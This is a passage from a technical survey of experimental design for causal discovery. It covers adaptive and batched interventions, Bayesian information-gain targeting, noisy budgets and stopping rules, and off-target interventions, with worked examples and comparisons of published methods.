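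Their example is a path of 100 variables with variable 42 as the root. In the first round, the experimenter sets variables 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100. The results for 40 and 50 show that the root is between them, so only variables 41 to 49 remain. In the second round, setting 42, 44, 46 and 48 directs all the edges that are left. The total is 14 experiments, and spacing the first targets slightly further apart lowers the worst case to 13. The same reasoning gives the best possible figures for other numbers of rounds:

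| Rounds allowed | Experiments needed in the worst case |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50 |
| 2 | 13 |
| 3 | 9 |
| 6 | 6 |

A second round provides most of the benefit. An experimenter who can look at the results once before choosing the remaining experiments needs about a quarter as many as one who must choose them all in advance. Choosing every experiment separately saves only seven more.

For general graphs, their algorithm treats cliques as the variables in this example. It arranges the cliques of each component in a tree, picks some that break the tree into parts of similar size, and sets every variable in them. In the last round, it sets all variables that still have undirected edges. With $r$ rounds, the number of experiments is at most on the order of

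$$r \, n^{1/r} \times \text{the verification number}$$

for $r$ up to $\log_2 n$, after which further rounds do not improve the guarantee. Choo and Shiragur also prove that no algorithm can have a better guarantee for all graphs, apart from constant factors. An experimenter with a particular graph might still do much better than this. With few rounds, even the best design may need far more experiments than the verification number, and nobody yet knows how to calculate that best design's cost for a given graph and number of rounds.

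### Cycles and hidden common causes

In a graph with cycles, setting a variable no longer reveals the direction of every edge at that variable. *Near-Optimal Experiment Design in Linear non-Gaussian Cyclic Models* (Sharifian, Salehkaleybar and Kiyavash, 2025) presents an adaptive method for choosing experiments when effects are linear, noise is non-Gaussian and there are no hidden common causes. Without cycles, these assumptions would make experiments unnecessary, because DirectLiNGAM could recover the graph from observational data.

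In a cyclic system, passive data identify the equations but not which variable each equation determines. Suppose X causes Y, Y causes Z and Z causes X. The equation $Y = aX + N$ can be rearranged as $X = Y/a - N/a$, which looks like an equation for X with Y as the cause. Rearranging all three equations this way reverses the cycle, and the reversed system produces the same passive data. If the experimenter sets X, the true equation for X stops holding while the other two still hold. The experiment therefore identifies the equation for X, which contains X's direct causes. The other two equations can then be matched to Y and Z in only one way, so one experiment is enough to determine the direction of this cycle.

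In larger systems, each candidate graph is a different way of assigning equations to variables. Sharifian and colleagues pick the target expected to eliminate the most candidates, treating all of them as equally likely. If a fraction $p_i$ of the $N$ remaining candidates assign equation $i$ to the target, the expected number eliminated is

$$N \sum_i p_i (1 - p_i).$$

A random sample of assignments gives an estimate of these fractions. An experiment is never expected to eliminate more candidates after other experiments than before them. Because of this, for any fixed number of experiments, the greedy rule is expected to eliminate at least $1 - 1/e$ (about 63%) as many candidates as the best adaptive strategy. This guarantee doesn't give the number of experiments needed for full identification, but in simulations on random graphs that number was close to a lower limit, the size of the smallest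 set of variables whose removal breaks every cycle.

Xu and Zhang, whose worst-case limit for systems with both cycles and hidden common causes appeared in the previous section, also give a procedure for learning such systems. It has four stages, and the experimenter plans later stages using the graph found so far:

1. Find out which variables affect which others, directly or indirectly. Variables that affect each other form a group.
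2. Put the groups in causal order and find every direct arrow.
3. Look for hidden common causes of pairs that have no arrow between them. Once the known causal routes are blocked, any remaining dependence reveals one.
4. Look for hidden common causes of pairs with an arrow in one direction. The experimenter compares how Y behaves when X happens to have a certain value with how Y behaves when an intervention gives X that value. If the other known routes between them are blocked, a difference reveals a hidden common cause.

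The number of experiments used to find the arrows and the hidden causes in the third stage matches the worst-case lower bound up to logarithmic factors. Another version of the procedure works with a lower limit on the number of targets per experiment. Neither version can detect a hidden common cause of two variables that directly cause each other.

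## Choosing the experiment expected to be most informative

The adaptive methods so far assume that the essential graph is known and that every result is free of error. An experimenter with a few hundred noisy measurements usually can't assume either. Some links may be spurious, an apparent response may be due to chance, and background knowledge may make some graphs much more plausible than others. Bayesian experimental design handles this by giving each candidate graph a probability and choosing the experiment expected to most reduce uncertainty about which is correct. Dennis Lindley proposed the general approach in 1956. In 2001, Tong and Koller's *Active Learning for Structure in Bayesian Networks* and Murphy's *Active Learning of Causal Bayes Net Structure* applied it to causal graphs.

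### Expected information gain

The calculation has four steps:

1. Give each graph $G$ a probability $P(G)$, based on background knowledge and any data collected so far.
2. For each possible experiment $a$, work out how likely each result $y$ is under each graph, and average over the graphs: $P(y \mid a) = \sum_G P(y \mid G, a)\,P(G)$.
3. For each possible result, use Bayes' rule to find what the probabilities of the graphs would become.
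4. Compare the uncertainty now with the average uncertainty afterwards.

The measure of uncertainty is entropy, $H(G) = -\sum_G P(G) \log_2 P(G)$. Its unit is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. The expected information gain of an experiment is

$$\text{EIG}(a) = H(G) - \sum_y P(y \mid a)\, H(G \mid y, a).$$

The experimenter runs the experiment with the highest expected information gain, updates the probabilities of the candidate graphs and repeats the calculation. Murphy derives the same rule from decision theory. If the payoff is the logarithm of the probability that the experimenter assigns to the true graph after the experiment, the experiment with the highest expected information gain also has the highest expected payoff.

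Take X→Y→Z, X←Y←Z and X←Y→Z again, with a probability of 1/3 each. The entropy is $\log_2 3 = 1.585$ bits. With ideal interventions, the three possible targets compare as follows:

| Target | Possible results | Average entropy left | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | one graph left (probability 1/3) or two (2/3) | 0.667 bits | 0.918 bits |
| Y | always one graph left | 0 | 1.585 bits |
| Z | one graph left (1/3) or two (2/3) | 0.667 bits | 0.918 bits |

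When all graphs are equally likely and results are error-free, this is the same as He and Geng's entropy rule. The Bayesian version also works when neither condition holds. Suppose the experimenter is 80% sure of X→Y→Z and gives the other two graphs 10% each. Y is still the best target, at 0.922 bits, but X (0.722 bits) is now much better than Z (0.469 bits), because setting X directly tests the most likely graph.

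If the probabilities are equal again, but each reading of whether a variable responded is wrong 10% of the time, the expected gain from setting Y falls from 1.585 to 0.886 bits, and the expected gain from setting X falls from 0.918 to 0.678 bits. Setting Y a second time is now worthwhile, whereas with error-free results it would add no information. With noisy readings the expected gain never reaches zero, so the experimenter also needs a rule for when to stop.

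### Why the exact calculation soon becomes impossible

The sums run over every graph and every result. Murphy gives the number of possible causal graphs as 25 for three variables, 29,281 for five and about $4.2 \times 10^{18}$ for ten. If the variables are binary, an experiment on $n$ of them has up to $2^n$ possible results. Each graph also has unknown effect strengths, which the calculation has to average over.

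Murphy's program samples graphs by a random walk. It adds, removes or reverses one edge at a time, and accepts or rejects each step so that it visits graphs in proportion to their probability. It uses a few hundred of the visited graphs in place of the full set, and a sample of results in place of all $2^n$ possible results. According to Murphy, Tong and Koller's algorithm samples causal orderings of the variables instead. Ten variables have only about 3.6 million orderings, and once the order is fixed, the algorithm can work out the direct causes of each variable separately. It minimises the sum of the uncertainties about each pair of variables, which is faster to compute but can count the same uncertainty twice when the directions of two edges depend on each other.

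Agrawal, Squires and colleagues (2019), in *ABCD-Strategy*, extended the approach to batches of experiments with a fixed number of samples. They draw graphs either by a random walk or by the bootstrap, which resamples the data many times and fits a graph to each resample. They weight each graph by how well it explains the real data, using only that graph's best-fitting effect strengths.

Unlike rules that count newly directed edges, ABCD can assign more samples to an intervention that the experimenter has already used. Agrawal and colleagues prove that, with single-target interventions, the probability of the right answer approaches 1 as batches and samples accumulate. But they show that an earlier score, based on the expected number of newly directed edges, can keep selecting the same interventions forever and never resolve the graph.

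Step 3 also adds computation because it requires a new round of Bayesian inference for every imagined data set. Zemplenyi and Miller (2021) avoid this in *Bayesian optimal experimental design for inferring causal structure* by computing the score from simple summaries of the current probabilities.

### Looking for disagreement

Expected information gain can also be written the other way round:

$$\text{EIG}(a) = H(\text{result}) - \text{average over graphs of } H(\text{result} \mid \text{graph}).$$

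In the noisy example, the result of setting Y has an entropy of 1.824 bits overall, but only 0.938 bits once the graph is known. The difference, 0.886 bits, is the expected information gain. A good experiment therefore has a result that is hard to predict overall but easy to predict once the graph is known, because the candidate graphs imply different results.

*Interventions, Where and How?* (Tigas, Annadani and colleagues, 2022) uses this form in a method called CBED. The method samples causal models, simulates each possible intervention on all of them and measures how much the predicted outcomes differ between models. The models can include nonlinear effects, represented by neural networks.

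Active intervention targeting (AIT), which Scherrer, Bilaniuk and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learning Neural Causal Models with Active Interventions*, uses a cruder measure. It simulates the intervention on a sample of graphs and calculates

$$D = \frac{\text{variance between the graphs' average results}}{\text{variance of the results within each graph}}.$$

Dividing by the variance within graphs lowers the score of targets whose results vary widely under every graph. Tigas and colleagues later proved that $D$ approximates expected information gain when results follow a normal distribution. Because the numerator compares only averages, $D$ cannot distinguish two graphs that predict the same average but different spreads.

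*Trust Your ∇* (Olko, Zając and colleagues, 2022) introduces GIT, a method that chooses interventions using gradients instead of estimating information. GIT works with discovery algorithms that store a probability for every edge and adjust these probabilities by gradient descent. For each possible target, it simulates data from the current model and calculates the gradient, which measures how strongly those data would change the edge probabilities. It then picks the target with the largest average gradient. A large change isn't always informative, and Olko and colleagues warn that GIT can favour variables with many neighbours simply because they involve more edges.

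### How much better than random?

All of these methods take computing time, so it is natural to compare them with picking targets at random. Murphy made this comparison on three standard test networks, allowing up to two targets per experiment. On networks of five and eight variables, chosen interventions revealed the structure much faster than random ones, and random ones did better than passive observation. On a 12-variable network for diagnosing car faults, chosen interventions did no better than random ones, and Murphy suspected this was because his program had not sampled graphs for long enough. The tests were small, with five or ten runs per network.

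Scherrer and colleagues report a larger advantage for AIT on graphs of 15 variables. The table gives the number of edges that one would have to add, remove or reverse to correct the learned graph:

| True graph | Errors with random targets | Errors with AIT |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0 | 0 |
| Collider | 0 | 0 |
| Tree | 2 | 0 |
| Tree-like graph with extra edges | 7 | 0 |
| Complete graph | 24 | 7 |
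| Random graphs, lowest density | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| Random graphs, highest density | 7.2 | 0.0 |

The advantage grows with the number of edges. It disappears for the simplest graphs and for the two networks taken from real problems. Both methods made six errors on a protein-signalling network and none on a small medical one, although AIT needed fewer samples to reach these results.

Olko and colleagues' results are much less favourable to AIT. They compared four methods on 12 graphs, half of them synthetic with 25 variables and half from real applications. Each round provided 32 samples from one intervention, and they evaluated the methods after 33 and after 100 rounds, which makes 24 comparisons. These are the numbers of comparisons in which each method was the best or statistically tied with the best:

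| Measure | Random | GIT | AIT | CBED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors at the end | 22 | 17 | 10 | 7 |
| Average errors over the whole run | 12 | 18 | 6 | 6 |

Random targeting was the hardest method to beat by the end. GIT's advantage was getting close to the right graph sooner, mainly in the shorter runs.

Part of the discrepancy may come from what "random" means. Olko and colleagues' random method picks only from variables it has not yet targeted, and starts again once it has targeted them all. When results are error-free, $N-1$ single-target experiments are enough to determine the causal structure even in the worst case, so this rotation soon leaves little room for a cleverer method to do better. The two teams also used different discovery algorithms.

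A further test by Olko and colleagues supports this explanation. They raised the number of samples per intervention to 1,024 and allowed 25 rounds for 25 variables. GIT had the lowest average error on all six synthetic graphs, for example 5.0 against 9.9 for random targeting on the collider graph. But on five of the six graphs, GIT targeted each variable exactly once, just as the random method did, so its advantage there came entirely from the order of the interventions. On the complete graph, the order hardly helped (100.9 for GIT against 101.1 for random), while CBED (116.0) and AIT (120.1) did worse than random.

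In Tigas and colleagues' own tests, CBED did better than random targeting on synthetic graphs with 50 variables and about one edge per variable. They expected careful selection to help more on sparse graphs, because many variables there have few or no effects to discover. On simulated gene networks of the same size, CBED was clearly better for two *E. coli* networks, but they concede that random targeting "still remains a competitive choice".

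A sophisticated rule for choosing experiments is unlikely to help much when the experimenter can target every variable once or twice. Choosing well matters more when the budget may run out early or when intervening on most variables would reveal nothing.

### Choosing the value as well as the target

An experimenter who intervenes on X must also choose its value. Suppose X averages 0, and the question is whether Y varies around 0 regardless of X or follows $Y = 0.5X + N$, where the noise $N$ has a standard deviation of 1. If the experimenter sets X to 0, Y averages 0 under both hypotheses. If the experimenter sets X to 6, Y still averages 0 under the first hypothesis but averages 3 under the second, so a few samples are enough to tell them apart.

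Most earlier methods, including ABCD, set each target variable to a fixed value, while CBED searches for the best value. For each target, it calculates the expected gain at a few values, fits a smooth curve with error bars, and next tries the value where the gain could plausibly be highest. In the 50-variable tests, this search worked better than setting every target to 0. Drawing values from those already seen in passive data did worst, probably because the sampled models already made similar predictions for those values.

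Searching for a batch one intervention at a time took 285 seconds when the search also chose the value for each intervention, and 33 seconds when it didn't. Tigas and colleagues reduced the 285 seconds to 24 by scoring all the candidates once and then drawing the batch at random, with better-scoring candidates more likely to be drawn. The resulting graphs were about as accurate.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Intervention Optimization for Causal Discovery*, question whether information gain is the right target when the experimenter wants to decide whether one hypothesis is true. They use the Bayes factor, the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Their method picks the intervention value most likely to move the Bayes factor past a threshold, such as 10 to 1, in the correct direction.

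In a test on two variables with 5,000 passive observations, the method usually reached strong evidence sooner than choosing values at random or for information gain when X did not cause Y. When X did cause Y, it had no clear advantage. The experimenter must also know the general form of the effect in advance, which is a demanding requirement when it is unclear whether the effect exists.

### Asking one question instead of learning the whole graph

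Experimenters often don't need to know the whole graph. A drug developer, for example, may only want to know whether blocking one protein changes one symptom. The same formula applies if we replace the entropy of the graph with the entropy of the answer to that question.

In the X–Y–Z example, suppose the only question is whether X affects Z. The answer is yes for X→Y→Z and no for the other two graphs, so the initial uncertainty about the answer is 0.918 bits. Setting X removes all of this uncertainty. Setting Y does too, but it also provides information irrelevant to the question. Setting Z removes only 0.252 bits on average, although X and Z are equally good targets for learning the graph. If Y is hard to manipulate, the experimenter should set X.

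Agrawal and colleagues allowed for questions about one feature of the graph, such as whether one gene is downstream of another. *Goal-Oriented Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design for Causal Learning* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) extends this to questions about the size of an effect. In its introductory example, the question is what happens to variables 5 and 6 if variable 3 is set to 10. A design for learning the whole model intervenes on variables 1 and 2, while the goal-oriented design intervenes on 3 and 2. The whole-model design gave more information about the model's parameters but a much worse answer to the question.

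Zhang and colleagues also found that question-directed experiments gave more accurate predictions than graph-directed or random ones on ten-variable graphs with nonlinear effects. On a simulated *E. coli* network, the advantage appeared only after the third round of experiments. For another question about an *E. coli* network, question-directed and graph-directed experiments differed little, and random targeting was competitive. Zhang and colleagues think one gene there was informative about both the question and the graph, which would explain the small difference between the two designs. They don't fully explain why random targeting did well.

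### Planning more than one experiment ahead

Always choosing the experiment expected to be most informative is a greedy strategy, and it can do worse than planning ahead when the number of experiments is limited. Suppose six equally likely hypotheses form a grid of two rows and three columns. One experiment reveals the row (1 bit) and another reveals the column (1.585 bits), so together they always identify the hypothesis. A third experiment can identify three of the hypotheses individually but can't distinguish among the other three, the two in column 1 and the upper one in column 2. Its expected gain is 1.79 bits, so a greedy experimenter runs it first. Neither the row nor the column experiment can fully separate the remaining three, because two of them share a row and two share a column. If only two experiments are allowed, the greedy experimenter therefore fails to identify the hypothesis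 a third of the time.

When a batch of experiments is chosen greedily to learn the whole model, its expected information gain is at least 63% of the best possible batch's, because an experiment never adds more expected information after others than before them. The same bound applies to Sharifian and colleagues' greedy rule for cyclic systems.

That reasoning can fail when the goal is to answer a single question. Suppose we want to know whether a drug helps with a disease. The drug changes the level of a protein, the protein changes the course of the disease, and each effect is equally likely to be positive or negative. One experiment can test the first effect and another can test the second. Either experiment alone provides zero bits about the answer because the other sign is still unknown, but both together settle it. A greedy rule scores each experiment at zero, so it gives no reason to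 run either.

Zhang and colleagues therefore train a neural network to choose whole sequences of experiments. They train it on simulated systems drawn from the prior, rewarding sequences that make the final answer more certain. Training took about 7 hours on one graphics processor for 10 variables and 40 hours for 30. Once trained, the network chooses each experiment in less than a second. On 30-variable graphs with linear effects, it beat random targeting and a greedy version of CBED by a margin that grew with the number of experiments. The margins were smaller with nonlinear effects.

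In further tests with 50 variables, choosing the experiment expected to be most informative led to an average of 179 edge errors on graphs with a few highly connected variables, compared with 201 for random targeting. On denser graphs without such hubs, the averages were 351 and 358, a difference within the margin of error.

Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)*, use a small language model as the experimenter. ACE assumes that the causal graph is already known and learns only the form of each effect, so it addresses a different problem from the methods above. At each step:

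1. The language model reads a description of the graph, the current prediction errors and the recent experiments, and proposes four interventions.
2. A copy of the learner trains on data from each proposed intervention, and a score measures the improvement. The score also gives some credit for variables with large errors and for variety.
3. The learner receives data from the best of the four.
4. Training makes the language model more likely to propose interventions like the best one and less likely to propose ones like the worst.

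Step 4 uses only the ranking of the candidates. Cooper and Velasquez point out that this ranking stays fairly stable as the learner improves, while the gains shrink about 500-fold, which makes them a poor training signal.

On a five-variable system, the median prediction error was 0.61 with ACE, 2.21 with random targets and 1.99 with greedy information gain. ACE directed 99.8% of its interventions at the two causes of a collider whose mechanism was hardest to learn. When Cooper and Velasquez removed the credit for variety, ACE kept choosing one variable and did worse than random targeting, with an average error of 2.82.

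On 30 variables, ACE's lowest error during training averaged 1.95, compared with 5.80 for random targeting. By the end of training, ACE's error had risen to 4.13, with a standard deviation of 3.61 over only three runs. Random targeting ended at 5.85 with almost no variation.

The comparison also favors ACE because the budget excludes the trial data in step 2. These trials are easy to run in a simulation, but in a laboratory each counted intervention would require four more experiments. Cooper and Velasquez reply that the trials are needed only during training. They also found that random proposals with the same trials did no better than the simple baselines (an error of 2.10), so the extra data alone cannot explain the result. Still, an experimenter with one physical system and no simulator could not get these results within the stated budget.

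### When the prior is wrong

Expected information gain is calculated from the experimenter's own beliefs. If those beliefs are wrong, the experiment with the highest score may be a poor one, and the experimenter can't tell this from the calculation.

Suppose the true graph is the fork X←Y→Z, but the experimenter has ruled it out and considers the two chains equally likely. Setting X, Y or Z then has the same expected information gain, 1 bit. If the experimenter happens to set X, nothing responds, and the experimenter becomes certain that the graph is X←Y←Z. Setting Y would have exposed the mistake, because both X and Z would have responded, which neither chain allows. If the experimenter had given the fork a probability of even 1%, Y would have been the best target, with an expected gain of 1.07 bits. It is therefore safer to give unlikely graphs a small probability than to exclude them.

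Errors in the approximations can do similar damage. Olko and colleagues suspect that these errors, together with models that fit the system badly, explain why CBED and AIT sometimes did worse than random targeting, which uses no model and so is unaffected by a bad one.

Small errors in the prior seem tolerable. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on random ten-variable graphs with twice the edge density of the test graphs, and it still beat the alternatives. In another test, it still beat random targeting when the amount of noise changed. They accept that a large mismatch would be a problem. Their tests also used only simulated systems, where the prior was usually right about the general form of the effects.

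A simple safeguard is to choose a small share of the targets at random. Olko and colleagues prove that GIT then eventually finds the right graph, provided that the discovery algorithm it works with would do so given enough data. The random experiments slow the search a little, but they ensure that every variable is eventually tested, even those the model scores as uninformative.

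## Noisy results, limited budgets and when to stop

A real experiment returns a limited number of noisy readings, which can lead to the wrong conclusion. Suppose an experimenter sets X and measures Y. Y averages 1 if X causes it and 0 if not, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The experimenter concludes that X causes Y if the average reading is above 0.5, and otherwise that it does not. The conclusion is wrong 16% of the time after 4 readings, 2.3% after 16 and 0.1% after 36.

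Repeating an experiment uses readings that could have tested something else. Suppose 16 separate pairs of variables need this test and the experimenter can take only 64 readings. Taking four readings per pair gives about 13.5 right answers on average, but only a 6% chance that all 16 are right. Taking 16 readings on each of four pairs gives a 91% chance that all four answers are right, but leaves the other 12 pairs untested.

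Mistakes can also spread. Suppose every arrow in the chain of 50 variables really points from variable 50 towards variable 1. If a noisy result makes the edge between variables 1 and 2 seem to point the other way, Meek's rules will orient the other 48 edges wrongly too.

Theorists treat this trade-off as one of two problems. In the fixed-budget problem, the experimenter has a set number of experiments or samples and tries to learn as much as possible from them, with no guarantee of a particular error rate. In the fixed-confidence problem, the experimenter chooses an acceptable probability of error, $\delta$, and tries to reach it with as few samples as possible, without knowing in advance how many that will be.

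### Spending a fixed number of experiments

Ghassami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2017), in *Budgeted Experiment Design for Causal Structure Learning*, consider an experimenter who has passive data and can run $k$ experiments with one target each. The experimenter chooses all the targets in advance, so the experiments can run in parallel. The aim is to maximise the number of edges that a set of targets $I$ would direct, averaged over the graphs in the equivalence class $\mathcal{G}$:

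$$\mathcal{D}(I) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{G \in \mathcal{G}} (\text{edges directed by } I \text{ if } G \text{ is the true graph}).$$

For trees, the best choice has a simple form. Ghassami, Salehkaleybar and Kiyavash (2017), in *Optimal Experiment Design for Causal Discovery from Fixed Number of Experiments*, show that if every variable is equally likely to be the root, the experimenter should choose targets that cut the tree into pieces with the smallest possible sum of squared sizes. On a path, this means spacing the targets evenly. The path of 50 variables has 49 edges, and evenly spaced targets give these results:

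| Targets chosen in advance | Edges directed on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 26 |
| 2 | 35 |
| 5 | 43 |
| 25 | 49 |

An adaptive search finds the direction of all 49 edges with five experiments. An experimenter who must choose all five targets in advance still learns most of the directions.

For general graphs, the method adds targets greedily. It is guaranteed to direct at least 63% as many edges as the best possible set of targets, minus a small error from estimating $\mathcal{D}$ from sampled graphs. In simulations on graphs of 10 variables with two experiments, it directed 90% of the edges that passive data had left open, compared with 91.6% for the best set. It took 216 seconds, while finding the best set took more than 6,000. With three experiments, it directed over 90% of the edges in graphs of 20 variables. With five experiments, it directed at least 65% in five gene networks of 100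 genes each.

Picking the variables with the most undirected edges did worse than picking at random. Hauser and Bühlmann had found that a similar shortcut worked almost as well as the full calculation, but they tested it in adaptive searches. In a batch, the best-connected variables probably have many links to each other, so experiments on them reveal much of the same information.

Both methods assume error-free results, so they never repeat a target. *DODO* (Gregorini, Boldrini and Valerio, 2025) works with a budget of noisy observations of a linear system. Its algorithm first records the undisturbed system, then repeatedly sets each variable to twice the largest average recorded. It uses a statistical test to find which other variables changed, and removes links that another route can explain. In the hardest setting tested, its accuracy score was close to the maximum of 1, while two methods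 using only passive data scored 0.7 and 0.3. It lost its advantage at the smallest budgets. These comparisons show the value of intervening, but they don't test whether splitting the budget evenly across targets is a good use of it.

### How much evidence is enough

An experimenter who runs an ordinary 5% significance test after every sample, and stops only at a significant result, will eventually get one even if there is no effect. Xu and Zhang (2026), in *FOCUS*, point to medical trials, where stopping early for an apparent benefit can exaggerate how well a treatment works.

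A sound stopping rule needs a measure of evidence. If the true model gives an observation probability $p$ and a rival model gives it $q$, the observation provides $\log(p/q)$ of evidence against the rival. The average evidence per sample is the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(P \| Q)$, where $P$ and $Q$ are the distributions of observations under the true and rival models.

Take two separate links, A→B and C→D. Each variable is 0 or 1 equally often, and passive data have revealed both links but not their directions. A and B agree 80% of the time, while C and D agree only 60% of the time. If the experimenter sets B to 1, A is still 1 only half the time, whereas the rival arrow B→A predicts 80%. Each sample provides 0.223 of evidence against that rival on average, but none about C and D. Setting D provides 0.020 against D→C. (Setting A or C instead would provide slightly less.)

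To keep the probability of error below 5% whichever graph is true, the experimenter needs on average at least 2.65 of evidence against every rival. If only one variable can be set at a time, the split between B and D matters a lot:

| Share of samples on B | Evidence per sample against B→A | Evidence per sample against D→C | Fewest samples needed on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.112 | 0.010 | 260 |
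| 8.4% | 0.019 | 0.019 | 142 |
| 2% | 0.004 | 0.020 | 594 |

The best design spends over 90% of the samples on the weaker link, because D→C is the harder rival to rule out.

Xu and Zhang's lower bound expresses this in general. Let $\theta$ be the true model, $\lambda$ a rival, and $w_a$ the share of samples spent on intervention $a$. The fastest rate at which any design can collect evidence against its hardest rival is

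$$C(\theta) = \max_w \min_\lambda \sum_a w_a \, \mathrm{KL}(P_a^\theta \| P_a^\lambda),$$

and any method that meets the required error rate for every possible model needs on average at least

$$\frac{(1-2\delta)\log\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}}{C(\theta)}$$

samples. Lowering the permitted error from 5% to 1% raises this minimum by only 70%. Replacing a link with 80% agreement by one with 60% agreement raises it about elevenfold.

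### Track-and-stop designs

The best split of samples among interventions depends on the true model, which the experimenter doesn't know. A track-and-stop design estimates the model from the data so far, works out the best split for that estimate, and picks interventions to match it. It stops when the evidence against every rival model is strong enough.

Elahi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Online Experimental Design for Causal Discovery*, built such a design for variables with a limited number of values. They assume that the experimenter already knows the passive distribution exactly. Each combination of arrow directions at a target then implies a different, exactly known distribution of experimental results, so the experimenter only has to work out which of these distributions fits the samples. A target with ten undirected edges has at most 1,024 combinations.

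In simulations on complete graphs with five to seven variables and on a protein-signalling network, the method made fewer errors than four alternatives for the same number of samples. Two of the alternatives were adaptive methods designed for error-free results, so they were at a disadvantage. Elahi and colleagues also give a lower bound on the number of samples, but the printed bound is too high. It contains $\log(4/\delta)$, while their proof supports only $\log(1/(4\delta))$.

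The assumption about passive data matters more. When limited passive data gave the method a wrong essential graph to start from, the errors levelled off above zero no matter how many interventional samples it collected. The error probability $\delta$ covers only mistakes made after the passive stage.

### FOCUS

Xu and Zhang's method, FOCUS, starts with no data. It assumes linear effects, Gaussian noise, no hidden common causes and no cycles. The experimenter must also know limits on the effect sizes and the noise, including how weak a real effect can be. The goal is to find the true graph and estimate every direct effect to within $\epsilon$, with an error probability of at most $\delta$. The rivals in the lower bound are therefore all models with a different graph or with at least one effect that differs by $2\epsilon$ or more, since a single estimate can't be within $\epsilon$ of two values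 that far apart.

In each round, FOCUS either observes the system passively or sets one variable, and receives one sample. It then does the following:

1. It fits the graph, effects and noise levels to all the data so far.
2. It finds the rival that the current mix of interventions separates least well from the fitted model. For this step, a rival is any model with a different graph or an effect that differs by at least $\epsilon$.
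3. It gives more weight to the interventions that would best separate the two.
4. It picks the intervention that has fallen furthest behind its accumulated weight. If any intervention has had fewer than $\sqrt{t}$ of the $t$ samples so far, FOCUS picks the least-used one instead.

The exception in step 4 is called forced exploration. Like the random targets that Olko and colleagues add to GIT, it guards against a misleading early estimate. With six variables, FOCUS has 13 options, because it can observe passively or set any one variable to either of two values. Forced exploration makes it rotate through all 13 for roughly the first 170 samples. By 10,000 samples, the minimums guaranteed to the 13 options add up to only 13% of the total.

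To decide when to stop, FOCUS adds up the evidence against the closest rival:

$$d_t = \min_\lambda \sum_a N_t(a)\,\mathrm{KL}(P_a^{\hat\theta_t} \| P_a^\lambda),$$

where $N_t(a)$ is the number of times it has used intervention $a$ and $\hat\theta_t$ is the fitted model. If the fitted model is wrong, the true model is one of its rivals and must be at least $d_t$ away. Xu and Zhang derive an upper limit $f_t(d_t)$ on the probability of such a large discrepancy, and FOCUS stops when

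$$\frac{\pi^2 t^2}{6} f_t(d_t) < \delta.$$

The factor in front corrects for repeated checking. It divides the total error probability $\delta$ among the checks, with 61% for the first, 15% for the second, and so on.

Xu and Zhang prove that the expected number of samples grows in proportion to $\log(1/\delta)$, as in the lower bound. But their upper bound also has a constant, $\kappa_B$, in the denominator. With the settings of their six-variable simulations, $\kappa_B$ is about $4 \times 10^{-13}$, which puts the upper bound trillions of times above the lower bound. The same constant appears in the stopping rule, so applying the rule as written would take trillions of samples. The simulated runs did stop, so they presumably used a more lenient threshold, which the proof does not cover.

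### Why extreme values are enough in a linear system

When an experimenter can set X anywhere between −2 and 2, FOCUS considers only −2 and 2. In a linear-Gaussian system, setting X to $u$ shifts the averages of the other variables in proportion to $u$ and leaves their spread unchanged. The gap between two models' predicted averages is therefore proportional to $u$, and the evidence per sample has the form $c + bu^2$, where neither $c$ nor $b$ is negative. No value inside the range gives more evidence per sample than the end furthest from zero, whichever rival model the experimenter is trying to rule out.

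Testing only extreme values of X can fail when effects are nonlinear. Suppose $Y = 4 - X^2 + N$, where $N$ is noise, and in the rival model X has no effect on Y, so $Y = N$. Both models predict an average of 0 when X is −2 or 2, so these extreme values cannot separate them. Setting X to 0 separates them best, because the predicted averages are then 4 and 0. An experimenter who doesn't know the shape of an effect has to try intermediate values as well.

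### How well FOCUS performed

Xu and Zhang tested FOCUS on random graphs with five to seven variables, simulating 1,000 systems in each of five settings. They compared it with AIT, CBED and a method that chose interventions at random from the same options and used the same fitting procedure. FOCUS started slightly more slowly but soon had fewer wrong edges and smaller errors in the estimated effects than all three. Its advantage over the random method must come from the choice of interventions, since nothing else differed. The graph was often correct well before the effect sizes settled, so an experimenter who needs only the graph could stop sooner. As the permitted error $\delta$ fell from 10% to 0.5%, the number of samples before stopping rose roughly linearly with $\log(1/\delta)$, as predicted.

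The exact method is practical only for small systems. To fit the model and find the closest rival, it checks every causal ordering and every set of direct causes, whose numbers grow at least exponentially with the number of variables. Xu and Zhang suggest approximations for larger systems, but the exact method's guarantees don't automatically apply to these approximations.

### Interventions that miss their target

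All the methods so far assume that an intervention hits only the variable it is meant for. Gene editing with CRISPR often violates this assumption, because it can alter genes other than the intended one. Choo, Shiragur and Uhler (2024), in *Causal Discovery under Off-Target Interventions*, model each attempt as hitting a random set of variables. They assume that the experimenter knows how likely each kind of attempt is to hit exactly one end of a given edge, and sees afterwards which variables were hit.

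When interventions hit variables at random, the experimenter has to repeat them even if the measurements are perfect. If each attempt hits one of ten variables at random, hitting all ten takes about 29 attempts on average.

To verify a claimed graph, the experimenter still has to hit exactly one end of every covered edge at some point. Choo and colleagues give a method for doing this whose expected cost, for $n$ variables, is at most on the order of $\log n$ times the minimum. Finding an unknown graph is much harder. Suppose a hub is linked to 99 other variables, and no available action hits the hub. If one of the 99 is the root, a single attempt aimed at it would verify the graph, but an experimenter who doesn't know which one it is may have to try most of them.

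Choo and colleagues therefore compare their search algorithm's cost with the cost of verifying the most expensive graph in the equivalence class. For $n$ variables, the algorithm's expected cost is at most on the order of $\log^4 n$ times that verification cost. With 1,000 variables, $\log^4 n$ is more than 2,000, so the guarantee is weak for systems of realistic size. In simulations, the algorithm clearly beat random choice but did not significantly outperform some simple adaptations of methods designed for accurate interventions.

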